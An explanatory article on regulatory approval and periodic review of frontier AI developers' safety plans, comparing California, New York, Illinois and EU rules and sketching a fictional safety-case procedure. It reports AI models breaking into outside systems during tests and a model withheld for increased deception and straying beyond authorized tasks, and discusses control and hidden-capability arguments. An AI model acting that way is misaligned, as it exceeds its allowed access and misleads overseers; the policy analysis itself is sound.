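# Regulator approval and periodic review of AI developers' management plans

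## What does it mean to approve a developer's management plan?

A government that wants to limit the risks of artificial intelligence can require AI developers to write management plans. A management plan describes the risks a firm creates, the measures it takes against them, who is responsible for those measures, and how the firm checks that they work. Some laws require only that the developer write the plan, or write and publish it. Stronger laws require plan approval, which means the developer may not proceed until a regulator has accepted the plan. The regulator may also conduct periodic reviews, re-examining the plan and how the firm carries it out at set intervals or after a specified event.

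California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the most advanced AI models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as based on transparency, published safety plans and incident reports. Approval goes further than these measures, and some regulators outside AI were already using it more than twenty years ago.

### Three ways to regulate a risky business

Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan for and manage its own risks. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes it from two more familiar kinds of rule by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Technology rules apply while the firm is acting, and specify the equipment to use or the steps to follow. Performance rules apply at the end, and specify a result but leave the means to the firm. Management rules apply at the planning stage. The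 firm must study its own hazards, write down how it will control them and, in most such regimes, follow that plan.

Meat plants differ too much for a single technology rule, such as one fixing the type of oven, to suit them all. A performance rule might cap the amount of *Salmonella* in a sample, but fresh meat sometimes has to ship before the laboratory results come back. Inspectors long relied on looking at carcasses and smelling them, which does not reveal microbes, so in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules built on a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The plant draws a flow chart of its process, lists what could go wrong at each stage, and identifies the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard. For each point it sets a limit, such as a minimum temperature for a cooked product, and states how often staff will check the limit, what they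 will do after a breach, and what records they will keep. Inspectors can read all of this and take their own samples.

Coglianese and Lazer point out that the plant can start work without the department's approval of its plan, although the department can later find the plan deficient. They list three ways a regulator can handle a plan: approve it in advance, keep it on file without approving it, or look at it only during an inspection or after an accident. In 2003, Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance, while the United States did not do so for similar businesses.

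In practice, regulators mix the types. For example, the department kept performance limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* alongside HACCP. Governments favor management rules mainly where firms vary widely and results are hard to measure. There is some evidence that compulsory planning reduces harm.

### What goes into an AI developer's plan

Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers, the few companies that build them. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that legal terms vary and are not synonyms. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, used "dual-use foundation models", while the EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Each law also sets its own threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes in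 *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* to cover developers that have used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train a single model and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

Frontier developers already write management plans for severe risks. These documents, called safety frameworks, set out how a company will evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced models before and during use. An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as find and exploit a software flaw, or what it tends to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in 2023.

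*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists four components that a framework should have. The developer identifies risks, including ones nobody has listed yet. It analyses them by stating how much risk it will accept and choosing measurable signs that the risk is rising. It treats them through security against model theft, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that both work. Finally, it governs the process by setting out who makes decisions and who oversees the decision-makers.

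The middle of such a plan is a set of if-then commitments. One might say that if evaluations show that a model gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen, the safeguards must withstand a stated level of attack by expert testers before release, and the company must pause if they cannot. The evidence that the company has met this requirement may be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Stelling and colleagues distinguish arguments that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

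Management plans for AI can cover more than catastrophic risks. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) propose plans for any AI tool that could do serious harm. The firm would document the tool's current uses, its goals, and the ways it could fail or hurt someone. The work follows a cycle known as plan-do-check-act. The firm plans by listing possible harms and choosing procedures to guard against them. It then trains and runs the system under those procedures. It checks whether the results match what it expected, using tests, attacks by its own testers (red-teaming) and reports from users. It acts on any gaps by changing the system or the plan, then begins again, so a plan that never changes suggests that the firm is skipping the last two steps.

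Coglianese and Crum give an example of what an outside reader might add to a plan. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never reached a stable classification of her as a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else, and the human monitor was not watching the road. Coglianese and Crum speculate that if the company had needed to get comments on its plan from a regulator or an outside auditor, "perhaps" someone would have asked for more testing at night.

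### The case for a leash

In their title, Coglianese and Crum object to "guardrails," the word politicians often use when they talk about AI rules. A guardrail is fixed and works only where someone already knows the course of the road. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too much for that. The tools differ in purpose, internal design and training data, and a single tool can change as its developer updates it or as it processes new data. A fixed rule such as a ban on using race as a variable also will not end discrimination if the model infers race from zip codes. A performance test makes sense for an AI braking system, which has one job, but much less for a language model that people use for thousands of jobs. In an earlier essay, The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese asked how safe is safe enough on such tests, and doubted that regulators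 could often define the answer in measurable terms.

Coglianese and Crum use the image of a leash because the firm may explore, but a person has to stay in control. They would still accept some fixed rules, such as one requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves, because both the risk and the remedy are clear in that case.

Their article mentions regulator approval in a single sentence. They write that the strength of a leash should reflect past performance. If a particular training set or design is known to leak sensitive information, for example, stronger measures may be necessary. They list more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, and "even regulator approval" and periodic review of the firm's plan and how it operates. They present approval as the most demanding of these measures and a possibility for cases with a known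 problem, not as a requirement for all AI. They do not explain how a regulator would decide, how often it would review, or what would follow a refusal. They do regard auditing "of some sort" as generally needed, since firms can otherwise produce their plans for form's sake (often called paper compliance).

A proposal to make regulator approval routine for every frontier developer's plan therefore needs more argument than this article supplies. The article does offer a starting point. Coglianese and Crum also hold that the leash should match the breadth of a tool's tasks and the harm it could do, and they single out general-purpose models as broad, but they do not conclude that such models need approval.

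### Five levels of obligation

Suppose a developer writes in its management plan only that it will "take appropriate precautions" before releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. We can compare how progressively stronger laws would treat this weak plan.

**The developer must write a plan** and keep it on file. The regulator can punish a firm that has no plan, and can ask to see the plan during an inspection or after an accident. The legislature decides separately whether the firm must also follow its plan. Coglianese and Lazer report that Massachusetts required users of large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan for reductions but did not require them to carry out the plans. At this level our developer complies, and quite possibly nobody outside the company ever reads the sentence.

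A law can require the developer to **publish its plan or file it** with the regulator. The regulator then has the plan before anything goes wrong, and can compare developers and notice when a company weakens a commitment. If the plan is public, journalists, customers and rival firms can do the same. California's SB 53 works at this level. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while government bodies verify what the companies claim. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The regulator still cannot insist on a better plan, so one that promises "appropriate precautions" would stand. ARI makes this complaint about the state laws, which require a developer to publish a framework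 but do not guarantee that it is adequate.

A regulator can have the plan audited. The auditor gets access to records, staff and perhaps the models, so the regulator no longer depends on the company's word. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports on a 2026 bill that would require independent audits of large frontier developers. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a bipartisan plan in which the auditors would be private independent verifiers licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models.

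What an audit can find depends on what the auditor is asked to check. ARI separates checking whether a developer follows its framework from judging whether the framework is good enough, and would let accredited private bodies do only the first. An auditor who checks only whether the framework is followed can learn little from our developer's sentence, and real frameworks have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is hard to show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Even an audit that finds serious failures only produces a report. To stop the developer, the government needs a further power and must choose to use it.

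When a developer must **have its plan approved**, it can't go ahead until the regulator agrees. At the lower levels, it can go ahead unless the government finds a violation and acts on it. The regulator can refuse approval without proving that anyone has broken a rule or suffered harm, which gives it bargaining power over the plan's wording. If a plan promises "appropriate precautions", the regulator can send it back and ask which precautions, who will test them, and what counts as a pass. Auditors can later check the developer against those specific commitments. Approval also puts the regulator in an awkward position if the plan fails, because it shares responsibility for a plan it accepted.

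**The regulator approves the plan, reviews it periodically, and can withdraw approval.** A single approval soon becomes outdated when models improve every few months. Under this last arrangement, the regulator checks whether the plan still fits the developer's models and whether staff are following it. If not, it can require changes, and the developer keeps its permission only if it makes them. Without the power to withdraw approval, the review is no more than an audit. Coglianese and Crum do not mention withdrawal, but their phrase covers approval of both the plan and its operation, and a regulator that can approve the operation must presumably be able to refuse.

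These duties do not have to come in this order. A regulator could approve a plan that the public never sees, or review a published plan that it never approved.

### Approving a plan is not licensing a model

Model licensing is government permission to train, use or release a particular model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for a licensing and certification scheme that legally clears a product for development, production and marketing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path that could lead to regulators approving particular training runs in advance, much as they approve rocket launches. The Senate draft reported in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) also counts as licensing, because the power to block applies to the model. Licensing was more prominent earlier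 in the debate, when OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models. Since then, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus has been emerging around published safety frameworks.

A regulator that approves a management plan is judging the firm rather than a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain the difference by comparing drugs with banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to examine the drug. A failure in a bank's own processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier developers are more like banks, because some of the worst risks are not properties of any one model. A foreign government could steal an algorithmic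 secret, an insider could sabotage a safety system, or two models that are harmless apart could become dangerous together. An examiner who looks only at the model up for release would miss all three. However, their argument is about whom a law should cover, not how strict its duties should be, so it supports regulating the firm but does not endorse plan approval.

Plan approval and model licensing also have different weaknesses. A developer with an approved plan can release new models without further approval as long as it follows the plan, so the regulator may never test the model that turns out to be dangerous. A licensing authority examines each model but learns little about how the company behaves between releases.

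Plan approval can amount to licensing in practice. This happens when a developer must amend its plan for every new model and get the amendment approved, or when the plan makes each release conditional on the regulator accepting a safety case. How often the developer needs the regulator's consent matters more to the distinction than what the statute calls the document.

In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026), a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to approval before release. He argues that nobody can certify in advance how a system will behave with tools that do not exist yet, in settings no regulator has imagined. He would rely mainly on continuous assessment of real-world behaviour, with advance testing only as a baseline. His objection applies most strongly to a one-off licence, but it also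 applies to a plan that a regulator approves once and never reviews. Periodic review partly answers it, because the regulator then sees how the system has behaved in use. It would not satisfy Stoica entirely, because he wants regulation to cover only conduct that would be illegal for a human, and a regulator with power over a developer's plan can refuse consent before any such conduct has taken place.

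## What must AI developers do now, without approval?

Frontier developers in the United States must currently follow one state law on catastrophic risk, California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the main duties in Illinois start a year later. The European Union also has binding rules, and six companies have made promises to the White House. None of these arrangements requires a developer to wait for a regulator to accept its safety framework.

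### Three state laws from one template

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies in full to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards for models that cross them, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and the risks of using models inside the company.

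The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, which is narrowly defined. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

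According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer whose framework covered model theft in one weak sentence would apparently comply, though leaving it out altogether would break the law.

The company must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarizing its risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about these risks or punish employees who work on them for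 reporting a danger. Employees can sue over retaliation, but only the state Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A developer must itself review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to accept the justification. A developer that cannot meet one of its own safeguards in time for a launch could therefore rewrite the safeguard, launch the model, and then publish its justification before the 30 days are up.

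New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill was not specific enough. In March 2026 she signed amendments that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), bring it into line with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York differs mainly in who enforces the law. An office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee it, and the department has broad power to write rules. The department might use that power to specify what a serious framework must contain. That would bring New York closer than California to judging plans, though developers still would not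 need the department's approval.

Illinois added an audit, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* identifies as the main way its law goes beyond those of the other two states. From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the terms. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, lists material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and recommends improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

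The auditor must decide whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act. The act requires the company to follow its own framework, so the auditor will compare the company's conduct with its promises, but does not have to judge whether the promises are good enough. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to securities law, because the state requires disclosure but leaves the public to judge which models are good or bad.

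According to Dunne (2026), the states seem to have coordinated the three laws. California's law covers transparency, New York's adds an oversight office, and Illinois's adds audits. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed this pattern, under the name "reverse federalism", as the basis for a national standard.

### The European duties

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. There is no revenue test. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

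In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that fills in the details of the act. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the act, while one that doesn't must show this another way. Most large American developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, the company writes a framework and gives the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, a copy within five business days of adopting it. For each model, the company decides what level of risk it will accept, tests the model, and sends the AI Office a report, normally by the day of release. Outside evaluators must take part unless the company cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one that has already proved safe. The public gets less information than in California, because a signatory publishes only summaries,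 and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

The AI Office does not approve the framework or the report. The same act requires an approved quality management system for some high-risk AI products, but not for general-purpose models. However, the Commission has much stronger powers than California to deal with a weak plan. It can demand documents and test the model itself. If it has a serious and substantiated concern, it can require further safeguards, and it can restrict the model or take it off the market. The fines are also much larger. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum of 3 percent is $600 million.

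| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for framework and audit | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| **Who has duties** | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or that the Commission designates |
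| **What they write and publish** | Public framework; public report for each model | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement | Framework and model reports to the AI Office; public summaries where needed |
| **Testing** | Developer's own assessments, by its own method | Same as California | Same, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | Mandatory evaluations, with outside evaluators unless an exception applies |
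| **Incident reports** | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **How often the developer revisits the plan** | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| **What the regulator can do about a weak plan** | Little, unless a required topic is missing or the developer breaks a promise | Same, but the department can write rules | Same; the auditor can recommend better compliance | Require safeguards; restrict or withdraw the model |
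| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the companies have promised the White House

Congress has passed none of the frontier AI bills before it, so federal arrangements rest on an executive order and a set of pledges.

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, after new models had proved able to find and exploit software flaws very quickly. His administration had mostly opposed AI rules until then. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that federal agencies design a classified set of tests, and the National Security Agency has the final say on which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model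 for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days, but the president worried that the order would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors.

All of this is voluntary. One clause states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* confirms that the government has no veto and that developers keep control of their release dates. The review focuses on cybersecurity, and neither law firm describes any role in it for the company's safety framework.

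In late September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and how well they are aligned, give the staff who oversee this enough authority, bring in independent outside assessors, and have an independent committee of the board review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

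The pledges had no dates at first. On December 3, the companies agreed on some dates with a White House task force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

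These are useful steps, and they come a year before the Illinois audits. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on New Year's Eve, then wait as long as it liked for the first report. The choice of auditor matters too. In October Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticized a draft bill from Anthropic that would have let evaluators certify themselves, and warned that they would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The same worry applies to any pledge that lets a company pick and pay its own auditor without outside standards for the job.

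### Does the government already approve releases?

A Senate bill would require approval before the release of each advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in passing, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If that is right, the United States already has something stronger than any of the state laws. However, they cite no legal authority for that approach, and the June order expressly creates none.

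At least two interventions fit their description. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the administration put export controls on Fable, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos model, because it feared foreign adversaries would use the model to attack American companies and infrastructure. The White House also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

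Export control statutes give the government power over what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals. Congress did not write them to judge whether a product is safe for Americans. That limit may not help a developer much, because a company that serves users worldwide over the internet and cannot verify every user's nationality may have to switch off a controlled model for everyone. In OpenAI's case, SiliconANGLE mentions an instruction but no legal basis. Companies have reasons to comply with such a request. Arnold & Porter notes that the June order leaves open what happens to a developer that declines to take part, and developers could infer from the Fable episode that refusing is risky.

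So the government does influence when powerful models come out, and it has at least one way to stop them. This is less regular than the word "approval" suggests, and it isn't approval of plans, because in both cases officials reacted to a particular model. As far as anyone has reported, the developer had no published standard to meet in advance and no procedure that would end in approval. Whether a company faces a ban therefore need not depend on how good its safety framework is.

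### Do developers keep to their own plans?

Before SB 53, AI developers published safety information voluntarily and unevenly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. One of them, xAI, missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished version and published it that August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but took weeks to publish the safety documentation, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul pledge. In SB 53, the California legislature found that major developers had made frameworks normal practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

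Companies have also loosened their frameworks after publishing them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping alone while competitors carried on would help nobody. SB 53, which was in force by then, required a published justification for such a change but did not prevent it.

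An early dispute over whether a company had broken its own framework followed OpenAI's release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It said it had no firm evidence that this model could do so and was confident that it had complied.

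Disclosure let an outside group compare what OpenAI had promised with what it had released, and OpenAI had to answer in public. But the whole dispute was about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written, and only the Attorney General could take it to court under SB 53. A regulator that had to approve the framework would have had reason to ask what the sentence meant before anyone relied on it.

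Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would go this way. The group argued that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California's first annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising the state on basic matters such as how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The law is new, and a short list of known breaches could mean that developers are behaving well or that nobody has checked closely.

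### The summer of 2026

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its newest models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during the company's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding, in which the test instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access when it did have access. OpenAI disclosed a breach too, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that months earlier OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security.

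SB 53 probably did not require either company to report these events. Tampering with model weights or losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must meet the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in during a badly configured test, with nobody hurt, probably fits none of these categories. The EU's code is better on this point because it makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable within five days whether or not anyone is injured, though it is less clear how that applies to a model not yet on the European market.

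A class action accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-fraud law at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs have no right to seek penalties under SB 53, so they cite it only to support their argument that the model's autonomy is no defense.

The same companies have also delayed or cancelled work on models when no regulator required it. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The problems reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He wrote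 that no incident had prompted the delay.

Both decisions presumably cost the companies money, which suggests that developers will not always release whatever they can sell. They are weaker evidence that developers don't need supervision, because OpenAI and Anthropic acted after a summer of alarming publicity, and each judged itself against a standard it had set. No outsider could have required either decision. The effect of one company's restraint may also be small. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

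### Could disclosure and testing be enough?

Defenders of the lighter duties argue that too little is known for regulators to approve plans. A regulator would need some idea of what a good plan looks like, and an idea formed in 2026 may be wrong by 2027. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks locking in rules that don't work and waiting leaves people exposed. They propose disclosure as a solution because it produces the evidence that later rules will need. AEI also favors starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets rules develop in response to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

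On this view, the present system already constrains developers. California makes it illegal for a company to break a promise it has published. Government testers can see the strongest models early when developers cooperate. Customers, journalists and legislators can read a poor framework and respond, much as investors respond to a bad prospectus.

This argument is weakest in its comparison with investors. Someone who buys a bad stock after reading the prospectus loses their own money. But an AI-assisted attack could harm people who have never used the model, and reading its developer's framework would not protect them. Disclosure helps them only if someone with power acts on it in time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September take roughly this position. They accept that voluntary transparency has improved, but argue that it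 will keep falling short without binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. They also complain that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

That complaint is a problem for anyone who defends disclosure as a way to gather evidence, because the companies decide much of what they disclose. They choose their own test methods, redact what they consider sensitive, and under SB 53 may not have to report an event like the ones in July. Making promises enforceable also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, which was already common in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined.

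Still, a legislature could fix much of this without requiring approval. It could widen the definition of an incident, set minimum contents for a framework, and require particular tests. It could also copy the Commission's power to order changes after the fact. But without an approval requirement, it could not guarantee that someone outside the company has found the plan acceptable before the company acts on it. Even that guarantee would have limits. Anthropic's testers believed they were running a sealed simulation, and an approved plan might well have included the same assumption. A reviewer would have had to check how the tests actually ran to catch the mistake.

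## How would approval and periodic review work?

Tarn is an imaginary AI developer that spends $1.4 billion a year on research, in a country where the law requires a regulator to approve developers' management plans. This section follows Tarn for two years to show the procedure in order. The dates and figures are fictional, but most of the steps come from published proposals or from industries such as nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that in those industries a regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a licence.

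### Who must submit a plan?

The American state laws identify developers mainly by how much computation they have used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's spending instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A computation threshold can miss a capable model. Their example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Computation is also awkward to count. The law would have to settle, for instance, whether work repeated after a failed training run counts twice.

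Tarn easily meets the spending test. The words "plans to" matter for approval because a regulator that noticed a newcomer only after a year of heavy spending would be too late to approve anything in advance. The test's weakness is that it can miss cheap models that are dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer if many smaller firms can build such models.

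### The submission

In January of the first year, Tarn submits its plan. Like existing safety frameworks, the plan covers the company's risks, capability thresholds and safeguards, and names the people in charge. To get approval, Tarn must also give its reasons. Buhl and colleagues argue that a developer must both show that it has followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, including why it set each threshold where it did. The plan should also state which later changes will need the regulator's consent, since that is easier to settle now than in the week before a launch.

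The regulator's staff would first check only that the submission is complete. If the section on internal use refers to a security test but omits the results, for example, they might return the plan after ten days. This check keeps the experts from starting on an incomplete plan and sets the date from which any deadline runs. A regulator could abuse it by repeatedly reporting new omissions, so the law might allow only a single list of them.

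Along with its plan, Tarn files a safety case for the model it already sells. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) borrows the method from British industry and works out how it might apply to catastrophic AI risk. Buhl and colleagues divide a case into an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope. The objective is the main claim, that the risk is low enough. The arguments break this claim into smaller ones, each of which the evidence has to support. The scope gives the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and for how long.

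Tarn's main claim is that its model does not create an unacceptable risk of a novice making a deadly pathogen. It argues that the model is not capable enough to help. Adapted from the steps that Clymer and colleagues set out for such an argument, the case looks like this:

| Smaller claim | Tarn's evidence | What an inspector might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have found the main ways to misuse the model | A report by biologists and security experts | Would a determined attacker think of something else? |
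| A model that fails certain harmless tasks could not help with the real ones | Experts' comparison of the two sets of tasks | Could a novice succeed without these skills? |
| The model fails the harmless tasks, even after extra training on correct answers | Test results | Can we rerun some of the tests? |
| The extra training would have revealed a hidden ability | The same training brings out other skills | Could the model use a method that the examples did not cover? |
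| The model will stay incapable while it is on sale | A forecast of improvements over the next year | What happens when the year is up? |

This argument fails if any one of its steps is wrong. Clymer and colleagues expect testers to miss some methods of attack, so they suggest a margin of safety, in which the developer shows that the model also fails at much easier versions of the dangerous tasks. Buhl and colleagues include a similar margin in their sketch of a case, to allow for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software. After that year, the developer has to prepare a new case.

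Once a model can do serious harm, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. Clymer and colleagues describe this argument (inability) and three others: safeguards would prevent the model from causing harm (control), the model would not cause harm even if it could (trustworthiness), or a credible AI adviser vouches for it (deference). Buhl and colleagues judge that developers can already make reasonable inability arguments, but that researchers know much less about how to support the others. Approval would therefore become harder to earn as models became more dangerous. Buhl and colleagues would still keep the requirement, and think a developer that cannot produce an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system should not deploy it.

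Specialists from older safety-critical fields have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most of this work concentrates on the finished model. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not because test planes did not crash. They also criticise *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a template for cyberattack risk, for putting evidence directly under a claim with no argument to connect the two. They worry about "paper safety", the safety-case version of paper compliance.

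The complaint is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who tell developers to start writing the safety case during design. But it is a good objection to any law that requires a safety case at release and nothing earlier. A company-wide plan lets the regulator ask about training data and design while Tarn can still change them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) recommends that company policies and safety cases inform each other, so a flaw in one model's case could lead Tarn to change its rules for every model.

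### Questions, a standard and a decision

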